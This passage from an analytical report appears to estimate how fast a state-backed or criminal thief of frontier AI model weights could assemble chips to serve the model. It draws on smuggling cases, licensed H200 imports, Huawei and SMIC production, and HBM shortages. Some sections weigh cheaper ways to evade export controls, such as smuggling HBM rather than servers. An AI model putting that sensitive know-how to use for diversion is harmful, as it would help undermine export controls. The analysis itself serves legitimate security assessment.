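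A single large smuggling operation can change the monthly rate. Prosecutors say that $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025. At $18,000 per H100e, that is about 28,000 H100e, or 14,000 a month, which is more than Epoch's estimate for all smuggling in an average month of 2024. One more supplier of that size would noticeably increase a thief's chip supply before the stolen model lost its lead.

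Profits are high enough to attract new suppliers. In 2024, one broker charged $103 million for servers that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while the US government spent about $55 million a year enforcing all its export controls.

By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices reward smugglers, but they also suggest that supply is not keeping up with demand. If smugglers could easily bring in twice as many chips, competition between them should have stopped the price from tripling. A thief entering this market would probably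 get many of its chips by outbidding other Chinese buyers, so its own inflow would grow even if the total number of chips entering China each month did not.

Some of those chips would already be in China. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that this figure is probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips. A thief who bought from these sellers would be buying from China's existing stock, so also counting those chips as new imports would count them twice.

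A few cases account for much of the known volume, which is the main reason to expect a slower response. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the alleged diversions total about 30,000 H100e over two years. Applying the same 80% accuracy and 25% detection rate gives 96,000, or 4,000 a month. That is probably too low, because small operations are harder to detect than large ones. Still, the dozens of sellers inside China may depend on a handful of sources outside it, and Epoch AI can't tell how much of their stock comes from large operations. Epoch thinks the recent disruption of several large schemes may have reduced the flow.

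A replacement for Megaspeed would need to order billions of dollars of equipment from companies that now have good reason to question such a buyer. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026, the US rule that restricts renting also extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Ten days after the government released the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had paused orders for its most advanced chips in the four Asian countries. One source told the paper that the pause would last until the government clarified how to obtain licences.

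The US government is also hiring more people to check where chips end up. It had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, and only one of them covered Southeast Asia. It should have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later, according to Mint. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. This might help investigators find smuggled chips sooner, but new officers and laws take time to have an effect, and chips that have already reached China are hard to recover.

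Stricter rules may increase smuggling for a while. Some data centres in Southeast Asia served only Chinese customers, and people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that smaller operators might make more money by smuggling their chips into China than by looking for new tenants. Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad. If a tenth of those chips were smuggled into China over six months, they would add 17,000 H100e a month, about as much as the Supermicro case at its height. This would be a one-off transfer of chips already in the region, and it could happen when a thief needed them.

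Smuggling could plausibly double during an eight-month lead if a large new supplier appeared or the region's data centres started selling their chips. A tenfold rise, to 400,000 H100e a month, is hard to believe because Epoch AI estimates that only 480,000 were smuggled in all of 2025.

### The imports that Washington allowed

Legal sales could have brought more chips than smuggling. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. A rule published in January 2026 put this into effect for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X. The government used to refuse such exports by default but now reviews each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, checks on buyers and a 25% tariff. Shipments of each chip to China also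 can't exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

Chipmakers asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Counting each chip as one H100e, the approved total is about a third higher than Epoch's estimate for two years of smuggling. If all the approved chips had arrived over a year, they would have added 73,000 H100e a month.

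No licensed H200s had reached China by May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, although at the start of the year it was reasonable to expect that many would arrive and become the country's main source of new computing power. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported the same month that more Chinese companies had obtained licences but deliveries were still negligible.

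This was mostly because the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, held back permission for large imports. In July, The Information reported that Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing had similarly restricted the H20 in 2025, after Washington allowed it again.

Shipments picked up in the autumn and then stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, roughly the manufacturer's price for an H100 in Epoch's data, that is up to 96,000 chips, or 32,000 a month. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans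 to resume.

Many of the chips may be very close to China's factories and data centres. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. CNA reports that several large Chinese internet companies had already received about 10,000 each.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia says it sold to China in the quarter. The sources may have exaggerated, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sales. If Chinese companies have paid for the chips, Beijing can probably release them easily, but if Nvidia or its distributors still own them, Washington could order the sellers not to deliver them.

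For a thief working for the Chinese government, the Hong Kong chips are therefore more important than any smuggler. Beijing's policy is to favour Chinese chips, but it could reverse that policy after stealing a model that runs best on Nvidia hardware. The full 600,000 chips would be enough for the largest of the three fleets, which has 500,000 H100e. Even if only 50,000 of the chips belong to Chinese buyers, they would be enough for the middle-sized fleet, and approving them would look like an ordinary trade decision.

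American policy can have effects just as large. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips in six months, and refusing them would have blocked more computing power than Epoch thinks smugglers supplied in 2024 and 2025. Someone estimating build time should therefore check the current import rules in both countries before refining the smuggling figure.

Another source of chips needs no large change of policy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion. If all of them arrived and each counted as only a tenth of an H100, they would add 300,000 H100e. But these are only orders, and Beijing could block the cards as it blocked the H20.

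### Low, middle and high inflows

The following rates are judgements based on the figures above, for a theft at the end of 2026. They are in H100e per month and include both smuggling and legal imports into China.

| Case | Smuggling | Legal imports | Total | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | The big smuggling operations stay closed, and neither government relaxes its rules |
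| Middle | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | Smuggling falls somewhat from its 2025 rate, and Beijing lets in small batches from Hong Kong |
| High | 80,000 | 75,000 | 155,000 | Smuggling doubles from its 2025 rate, and Beijing releases the Hong Kong chips over eight months |

The low figure for smuggling is a little below Epoch's average for 2024. It is above the 4,000 a month left after removing the two biggest cases, because small operations probably escape notice more often. The middle figure assumes that losing Supermicro and Megaspeed as channels reduces smuggling more than higher prices increase it, though newer chips and the operators looking for a way out of Southeast Asia could easily push the rate back to 40,000 a month. The high figure is still within Epoch's interval for 2025.

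Legal imports are less steady than the table makes them look. If Beijing released 600,000 chips at once, they could all cross the border in the first month or two, and the time needed to install them would become the limit.

In the build-time formula, *r* is the thief's share of these totals. A ministry working in secret with a few trusted companies might get a tenth of the middle rate of 40,000 H100e a month, or 4,000. A government that gave the stolen model priority over other projects could take most of the 40,000.

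## Estimating domestic chip production and its delays

Chinese factories probably add more computing power each month than smugglers do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100e, or about 73,000 a month, compared with the 40,000 a month that Epoch thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Huawei's output is less than 4% of the roughly 23 million H100e that Nvidia will make in 2026. That share matters for the race between the two countries, but a thief's build time depends on the absolute number, and one month of Huawei's production would more than cover the 50,000 H100e fleet.

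If the theft happens at the end of 2026, the chips made that year are already in the stock, and the inflow is what the factories finish in 2027. The 2026 figures are still the best place to start because they show fairly clearly which parts China is short of.

### From wafer to finished chip

An Ascend 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints many dies on each wafer (a thin disc of silicon) and discards the faulty ones. A packaging company then mounts two dies and eight stacks of HBM, which other companies make, on a shared base that connects them with thousands of tiny wires. Huawei builds the finished chips into servers, and the buyer installs them in a data centre.

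A 910C needs both dies and memory, so output depends on which of them runs out first. Some chips also fail during packaging. If a year's supply is *X* good dies and *Z* stacks of HBM, and a share *y* of the packaged chips work, then

working chips = *y* × min(*X*/2, *Z*/8).

We assume a yield (*y*) of 70%, slightly below the 75% that industry sources gave the think tank CSIS, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. With plenty of dies and 2 million stacks, Huawei could package 250,000 chips, of which 175,000 would work. With 7 million stacks, it could package 875,000, of which about 610,000 would work. At 0.76 H100e per chip, that is 11,000 H100e a month in the first case and 39,000 in the second.

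Both amounts of memory have some support. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. They also found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, after the United States announced controls on HBM but before companies had to comply.

The larger case requires 1.75 million dies, and Huawei may not have had that many. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* describes a 2025 forecast in which the bank JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026. At the midpoint of that range, Huawei could make at most about 290,000 working 910Cs, even with 7 million stacks of memory.

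### Dies or memory?

Patel and colleagues think memory runs out well before dies. They put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. According to 3DTested, 20,000 a month might be enough for several million chips a year. Patel and colleagues calculated that in 2025 SMIC could supply the dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older, single-die 910B. They expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips because it didn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Beijing seems to have seen the problem the same way. In trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM and the tools for making it. It didn't ask for lithography machines, which print the dies, or for more access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips.

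JP Morgan has some reason to be cautious about dies. SMIC can't buy the most advanced printing machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slow and causes more defects. This affects large dies most, because they are more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin a die. Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. The 910C has two of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400.

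JP Morgan counts dies of 700 square millimetres, so its forecast includes enough silicon for about 720,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1,070,000. If JP Morgan is right, Epoch's total for 2026 is several hundred thousand chips too high. Epoch assumes that HBM will limit production through 2028, and says its forecasts based on Chinese HBM would be upper bounds if dies or packaging ran short first.

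Prices suggest that memory is the bigger problem. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions that use the same dies, the 950DT with HBM and the 950PR with slower memory. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a shortage of components. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a rise of about 20% for the 950PR. A shortage of dies should have raised both prices by similar amounts, though the comparison is rough because the two reports are some months apart.

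### Where the memory for 2026 came from

Epoch AI built its estimate of 1.5 million chips from the memory available for each type. The H100e figures below are rounded, so they add up to slightly less than 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
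| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM, and half of all the chips use no HBM. Epoch thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT was already making in large quantities. One clue is a picture, said to be of the chip, in which the memory is too far from the dies to be HBM.

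The 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. This slows prefill only slightly, because prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, but in decode the 950DT can generate text up to two and a half times as fast. Huawei therefore saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

The 950PR makes up about 44% of Huawei's 2026 output in H100e, close to the 42% of chips that DeepSeek used for prefill, so the year's mix suits inference quite well. Once the stockpiled HBM runs out, 950PRs will be easier to make than the chips they would be paired with. China's 1.5 million H20s, which have fast memory but slow arithmetic, might fill that role, but this would require software that passes partly processed requests from Huawei's chips to Nvidia's.

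### The parts Huawei had stored

For two years, Huawei made more chips than Chinese suppliers could have supported, because it had stockpiled foreign parts. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei used a shell company to buy the dies, on wafers worth about $500 million. At a 70% yield, 2.9 million dies would make about a million 910Cs, which use two dies each, though Huawei put some of the dies into 910Bs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months.

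The memory stockpile came to about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Epoch AI worked out how much was left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, which held 16 gigabytes each. That is 166 million gigabytes.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Since a fifth of chips fail in packaging, these used up about 122 million gigabytes.
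- The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

Epoch adds another 150,000 chips because Huawei could use smuggled HBM in 2025 and save part of the stockpile for later. This brings the total to the 430,000 in the table. In Epoch's model, Huawei uses up the stockpile by the end of 2026.

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it could easily be wrong. If Huawei received 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, it had enough left for 410,000 chips instead of 280,000, and some of the stockpile could last into 2027.

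Epoch calls its figures for smuggled HBM highly speculative. It bases them on the published revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly smuggled HBM to China. Epoch assumes their unusually high sales were smuggled memory and estimates the quantity by dividing those sales by a price of $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it, but that there could be other sources.

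### Why the forecast of a fall was wrong

Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is five times as high and agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on what Huawei expects to ship.

More than half of the gap comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered chips with slower memory but thought them unsuitable for serving models on a large scale, and they didn't allow for a chip that Huawei would sell mainly for prefill. Most of the rest comes from the HBM stockpile, which they expected to run out by the end of 2025. Chinese HBM explains none of the gap, since they thought CXMT could supply enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips and Epoch's figure for CXMT and XMC together is 240,000.

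The forecast was about right on Chinese HBM but far too low on chips. Forecasts of chip output for 2027 could also be too low, because Huawei may find another way to use the memory it can get.

### Doubts about Chinese HBM

Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. In late October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT was about to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, with only 20% to 30% of the output meeting specifications. For SK Hynix, the market leader, the share is about 70%. A month later, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet and that Huawei hadn't named the supplier of its own HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

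Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a design that joins a control chip to a stack of five layers by bonding whole wafers together. Huawei will present the design at a conference in 2027. The wafers have to line up very precisely, so many stacks may be faulty.

CXMT may be making moderate amounts of older types of HBM for Huawei, or more of Huawei's memory may be smuggled than Epoch thinks. Without the 240,000 chips, Huawei's 2026 output would fall by only 14% in H100e, to about 760,000. But the total memory bandwidth of that output would fall by a quarter, so the effect on decode would be larger.

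### Other Chinese chipmakers

The other Chinese makers have sold a lot of chips, but most are weak. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's chip company T-Head has sold 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e), the Beijing chip designer Cambricon 170,000 (44,000), Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000 (26,000) and Hygon 160,000 (27,000). On average, each of these chips is worth between an eighth and a quarter of an H100.

Cambricon has the most ambitious plans. It aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). At the average performance of its earlier chips, that would add 130,000 H100e, or 11,000 a month. JP Morgan expected 300,000 to 350,000 chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, warns that competition for SMIC's production lines could sharply limit the increase. Since Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also want CXMT's HBM, some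 of their growth would reduce Huawei's output. A reasonable guess for all of these makers together is 10,000 H100e a month.

### What a thief can order in time

SMIC takes about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies and another two to package and assemble them, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by 3DTested. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a similar wafer and one to two months to package the dies, for a total of four to five months.

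Suppose thieves working for the Chinese government copy a model's weights on 1 January, and Huawei orders extra wafers the same day. The extra chips would be ready around 1 September. If they go into service in five weeks, as quickly as CoreWeave's, they would be running in early October. By then, a model with an eight-month lead would have been out of date for a month.

Every chip that Huawei finishes before September would therefore come from a wafer that SMIC had started before the theft. If output stays at 73,000 H100e a month, about 580,000 H100e are in production at any time. The government can't add to these chips, but it can decide who gets them. Redirecting them would take supply from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which Tom's Hardware lists among the companies that have ordered Huawei's chips.

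Memory is the only part that could arrive in time. If Huawei has spare dies, it could turn finished HBM into working chips in about two months. New HBM would take longer, since Epoch assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip. A million smuggled 16-gigabyte stacks would be enough for 87,500 910Cs at a 70% yield, or about 66,000 H100e. At Epoch's $15 per gigabyte, which it calls very conservative, the memory would cost $240 million, or $3,600 per H100e, compared with about $18,000 per H100e for the Supermicro servers. Even if HBM now costs several times as much and the rest of the chip adds a few thousand dollars, smuggling memory could be cheaper than smuggling servers. A million stacks also take up much less space than thousands of servers.

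This works only if the spare dies exist. They probably did in 2025 if Patel and colleagues are right about SMIC, but probably didn't if JP Morgan is right. This is worth finding out because a stock of dies without memory would let Huawei's output jump within a few months of a theft.

### Servers, buildings and power

Most of the chips in production are already allocated. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is about 80,000 H100e, and half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Once the site opens, its owner could run a stolen model there instead of DeepSeek's own. Until then, some of Huawei's best inference chips may have to be kept in storage.

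Huawei's customers can already install chips at large scale. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that they had set up more than 1,000 groups of linked 910C chips by September 2026. If each group is a CloudMatrix384, which has 384 chips, they installed at least 384,000 chips in under two years, or at least 16,000 a month.

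Huawei's newest systems link up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI expects them to be hard to assemble, since Nvidia had trouble with racks of only 72 chips. A thief who only wants to run a model doesn't need systems this large. DeepSeek's decode units, which generate its model's output, had 144 chips each.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. If each 910C needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the 50,000 H100e fleet needs about 130 megawatts and the 500,000 fleet about 1.3 gigawatts. An operator without that much spare power could switch off older chips, but would have to give up whatever work those chips were doing.

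A new building would add to the build time only if it took longer to finish than the chips. For chips ordered after the theft, builders would have eight months to finish it while SMIC and the packaging companies produced the chips. The risk is greater for chips that are nearly ready, because a delay at a site like DeepSeek's would keep them out of service during the months when the stolen model is most valuable.

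### Output in 2027 and 2028

With the stockpile gone, Huawei has to replace the 330,000 H100e that 910Cs provided in 2026. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Because these are year-end rates and a wafer started in August doesn't become a finished chip until January, Epoch reduces its estimate of 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Much of CXMT's 2026 expansion will therefore appear in the chip figures for 2027, if its yields are high enough.

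Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. This won't help much if HBM supply is what limits production. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, but only about twice the arithmetic performance and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Huawei would get more of both from the same supply of HBM if it kept making the smaller 950DT.

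Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e a year (roughly 83,000 a month) by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers, Epoch estimates that it would make about 11 million H100e a year, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch considers this much smuggling implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

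A smaller version of that case is a more worrying way for a thief to get chips. Smuggling as much HBM as Chinese makers supply, instead of ten times as much, would cost about $4 billion. It would double Huawei's output to 2 million H100e a year if SMIC could make enough dies. The alleged Supermicro diversion was worth $2.5 billion, so a $4 billion operation is plausible. At 167,000 H100e a month, Huawei could produce even the 500,000 H100e fleet in three months.

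The rates below, in H100e per month, are judgements about the eight months after a theft at the end of 2026. They cover finished chips, which would still take one to three months to install.

| Case | 950PR | Huawei chips with HBM | Other makers | Total | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | SMIC makes half as many 950PRs as Epoch expects for 2026, and CXMT's HBM stays scarce |
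| Middle | 30,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 55,000 | Huawei keeps making both 950s at about the 2026 rate |
| High | 40,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 | 90,000 | CXMT expands as fast as SemiAnalysis forecast, and SMIC has dies to match |

The middle total is based on the assumption that CXMT can't yet make up for the lost stockpile, so it is lower than Huawei's 73,000 a month in 2026. The thief could get far fewer of these chips. A secret project with a tenth of the middle rate would get 5,500 H100e a month, mostly from 950PRs and other makers' weaker chips unless the government gave it priority for the 950DT.

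## Comparing the two times: worked cases

If China used every smuggled chip and every chip Huawei produces to run a stolen model, it could build a fleet of 500,000 H100e in about four and a half months. With a quarter of those chips, it would take nearly 18 months. If the model keeps its lead for seven months, China would finish in time in the first case but almost 11 months too late in the second. Whether the fleet is ready in time therefore depends on how many of its new chips China is willing to commit to one model.

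The inputs to these sums come from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and the other estimates already discussed. The sums themselves are ours.

### The simple test

The build time is

*B* = *d* + (*F* − *S*) / *r*,

where *d* is any delay before new chips start going into service. As before, *F* is the target fleet, *S* the usable stock and *r* the monthly inflow, and the thief is in time if *B* is less than the remaining lead, *L*.

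New chips take one to three months to install, but some that arrived in the months before the theft will be nearly ready on the day it happens. A government that can claim those chips has the first of them running almost at once, so *d* is close to zero. A thief who first has to find a seller waits the full one to three months. The thief can adapt the model to Huawei's chips while new chips are being installed, so the time this takes matters mainly to a thief who relies on existing chips.

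Suppose first that China uses only newly acquired chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 40,000 H100e a month in 2025, and Huawei is expected to make another 73,000 a month in 2026. At the combined rate of 113,000 a month, gathering 500,000 H100e would take 4.4 months. With only a quarter of those chips, about 28,000 a month, it would take 17.9 months. Our middle estimates for 2027 total 95,000 a month, which would lengthen the times to 5.3 months with all the new chips and 21 months with a quarter of them.

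Across Epoch's 90% interval for smuggling in 2025, the faster of the two build times ranges from 2.8 to 5.6 months. Going from a full share to a quarter changes it much more.

Now suppose China uses the chips it already has. It had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. A quarter of that is 500,000, so the fleet exists on the day of the theft and the build time is zero, apart from any software work.

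The third thief starts with no chips and can get 5,000 H100e a month, an eighth of what Epoch thinks all smugglers brought into China each month. This thief needs 10 months to get 50,000 H100e and 100 months, or more than eight years, to get 500,000. A criminal gang could not afford even this slow rate, which costs $90 million a month at the price of the diverted Supermicro servers, or more than $550 million a month at the price CNA reports for H200 servers in mainland China.

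The table compares these build times with possible leads of two, four, seven and twelve months. GPT-5 kept the top score for two months. Epoch puts the average lag at four months for open-weight models in early 2026 and at seven months for Chinese models. A twelve-month lead would suit a model stolen well before its release, or one that is never released. If the fleet is ready before the lead ends, the table gives the months of full service left. Otherwise, it gives the share of the fleet in place when the lead ends.

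| Thief and target | Build time (months) | 2-month lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, all new chips, 500,000 | 4.4 | 45% built | 90% built | 2.6 months | 7.6 months |
| China, a quarter of new chips, 500,000 | 17.9 | 11% built | 22% built | 39% built | 67% built |
| China, a quarter of its stock, 500,000 | 0 | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
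| No stock, 5,000 a month, 50,000 | 10 | 20% built | 40% built | 70% built | 2 months |
| No stock, 5,000 a month, 500,000 | 100 | 2% built | 4% built | 7% built | 12% built |

With a seven-month lead, a two-month delay would cut the first thief's period of full service from two and a half months to less than three weeks. The thief in the third row would lose all of a two-month lead if its software took two months.

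The last two rows cover only wide deployment. A thief who gathers 5,000 chips a month could build the smallest of the three fleets, enough for a government's ministries, in one month.

### Counting chips by how early they arrive

The simple test counts a fleet that is 90% complete as a failure. It also treats the stolen model as equally valuable until another model catches up, although its advantage shrinks as the alternatives improve. A chip that starts serving the model in the first week is worth more to the thief than one that starts in the last week.

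We assume the lead falls in a straight line from its full size on the day of the theft to zero after *L* months. One H100e running the model for a month at the full lead counts as one lead-weighted chip-month, and a month at half the lead counts as half of one.

A chip that runs from the first day starts at 1 and ends at 0, so its average is ½. Over *L* months it earns *L*/2, and a stock of *F* chips earns

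*F* × *L*/2.

A chip that arrives after *s* months has only *L* − *s* months left. The lead has by then fallen to (*L* − *s*)/*L* of its original size, and it averages half of that over the remaining time. Multiplying the months by the average gives

(*L* − *s*)² / (2*L*).

If *m* chips arrive each month, *mL* chips arrive before the lead ends. Their remaining times are spread evenly between *L* and zero, and the average square of numbers spread evenly between zero and *L* is *L*²/3. The average chip therefore earns *L*²/3 divided by 2*L*, which is *L*/6. Multiplying by the number of chips gives

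*m* × *L*²/6.

If the first chip arrives only after *d* months, there are *m*(*L* − *d*) chips, and the same steps give an average of (*L* − *d*)²/(6*L*). The total is then

*m* × (*L* − *d*)³ / (6*L*).

Over a four-month lead, a stock of 500,000 chips provides 500,000 × 2 = 1,000,000 lead-weighted chip-months. An inflow of 28,000 chips a month provides 28,000 × 16/6, or about 75,000. The stock provides about 13 times as many, although the inflow totals 112,000 chips by the end of the four months, more than a fifth of the stock.

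| Chips | 2-month lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,750,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Inflow of 113,000 a month | 75,000 | 301,000 | 923,000 | 2,712,000 |
| Inflow of 28,000 a month | 19,000 | 75,000 | 229,000 | 672,000 |
| Inflow of 5,000 a month | 3,000 | 13,000 | 41,000 | 120,000 |

On this measure, the simple test is too harsh on the thief who gets all of China's new chips. That thief fails the test with a four-month lead, but still gets 30% of what the 500,000 chips in stock would have provided. The measure is too generous in one respect, because it keeps adding chips after the fleet reaches 500,000, and those extra chips are useful only if there are users for them. Stopping at 500,000 would cut the 2.7 million in the last column to about 2 million.

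Doubling the lead doubles what the thief gains from the stock of chips but quadruples the gain from the inflow. The two gains are equal when *L* = 3*F*/*m*. With a stock of 500,000 chips and an inflow of 28,000 a month, that requires a lead of more than four years. If the thief can use only 50,000 chips from stock, it requires a lead of a little over five months. New chips may therefore matter as much as old ones to a project working in secret with a few machines, but they hardly matter to a government that can commandeer data centres.

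Delays greatly reduce the value of a thief's chips, especially new ones. If nothing runs for the first month of a four-month lead, the value of the stock falls from 1,000,000 to 562,500 and that of the inflow from 75,000 to 31,500. A two-month delay leaves the stock with a quarter of its value and the inflow with an eighth. An export control that holds up a shipment by two months can hurt a thief a good deal even if every chip eventually arrives.

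The straight-line decline in the stolen model's lead is an assumption. Followers improve in jumps, and in the extreme case the model keeps its whole lead until a single new model eliminates it. A stock of chips would then yield *FL* and an inflow would yield *mL*²/2. In the four-month example, the stock yields 2,000,000 and the inflow 224,000, so the stock's advantage falls from 13 times to nine times.

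Assuming a long tail changes the result more. Ord's figure for the falling cost of training implies that stolen weights lose half their value every six months but never become worthless. If usefulness fell the same way, the stock would eventually earn 4.3 million and the inflow 2.1 million, only a factor of two apart. A line that reaches zero fits better here because what matters is the model's advantage over the alternatives, not its training cost, and that advantage is gone once the thief can download something equally good.

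### Subtracting what the chips would do anyway

Every chip that runs the stolen model could have run an open-weight one, so the thief gains only the difference in capability, which lead-weighted chip-months measure. In June 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro was 8.6 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the ECI. A million lead-weighted chip-months would be like running a million chips for one month with that 8.6-point advantage. The comparison with open-weight models applies to idle chips too, since their owners could download GLM-5.2.

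For easy work like the online coffee shop, the gain is zero from the start. It can even be negative, because the stolen model may need more chips per answer. Suppose its answers are worth 1 + *g* times as much as the open-weight model's and take *c* times as many chip-seconds. Each chip then produces (1 + *g*)/*c* times as much value as before, so the stolen model is worth running only while *g* is greater than *c* − 1. If *g* falls in a straight line from *g*₀ to zero, the thief should switch back after

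*L* × (1 − (*c* − 1)/*g*₀)

months. In AISI's comparison, a task cost about 2.5 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with GLM-5.2. If chip use followed those prices, which it may not, and a stolen model's answers were worth three times as much at first (*g*₀ = 2), an eight-month lead would be useful for only two months.

An answer that finds an unknown flaw in a browser may be worth any number of answers that don't, so a thief looking for such flaws can ignore the formula. For ordinary chat, a stolen model's answers are unlikely to be worth even twice as much as another model's.

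The thief could get round this by sending only the hard questions to the stolen model. Ord points out that operators can vary how much a model reasons from task to task, perhaps using 1,000 times the usual amount on a difficult mathematical problem and no extra on a simple one. Suppose a tenth of requests benefit from the stolen model and each takes 4.5 times as many chip-seconds as an ordinary one, the figure we found for long reasoning. A service that would have needed 500,000 chips then needs 225,000 for the stolen model. A quarter of China's inflow could supply them in about eight months, instead of 18.

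Chips taken from training would otherwise be used to develop new models. If the government moved them from DeepSeek and Moonshot to the stolen model, those companies' next models would come out later. The stolen model would then keep its lead over Chinese models for longer, which would improve the formula's result even though the delay would be bad for China.

### How much the usable share matters

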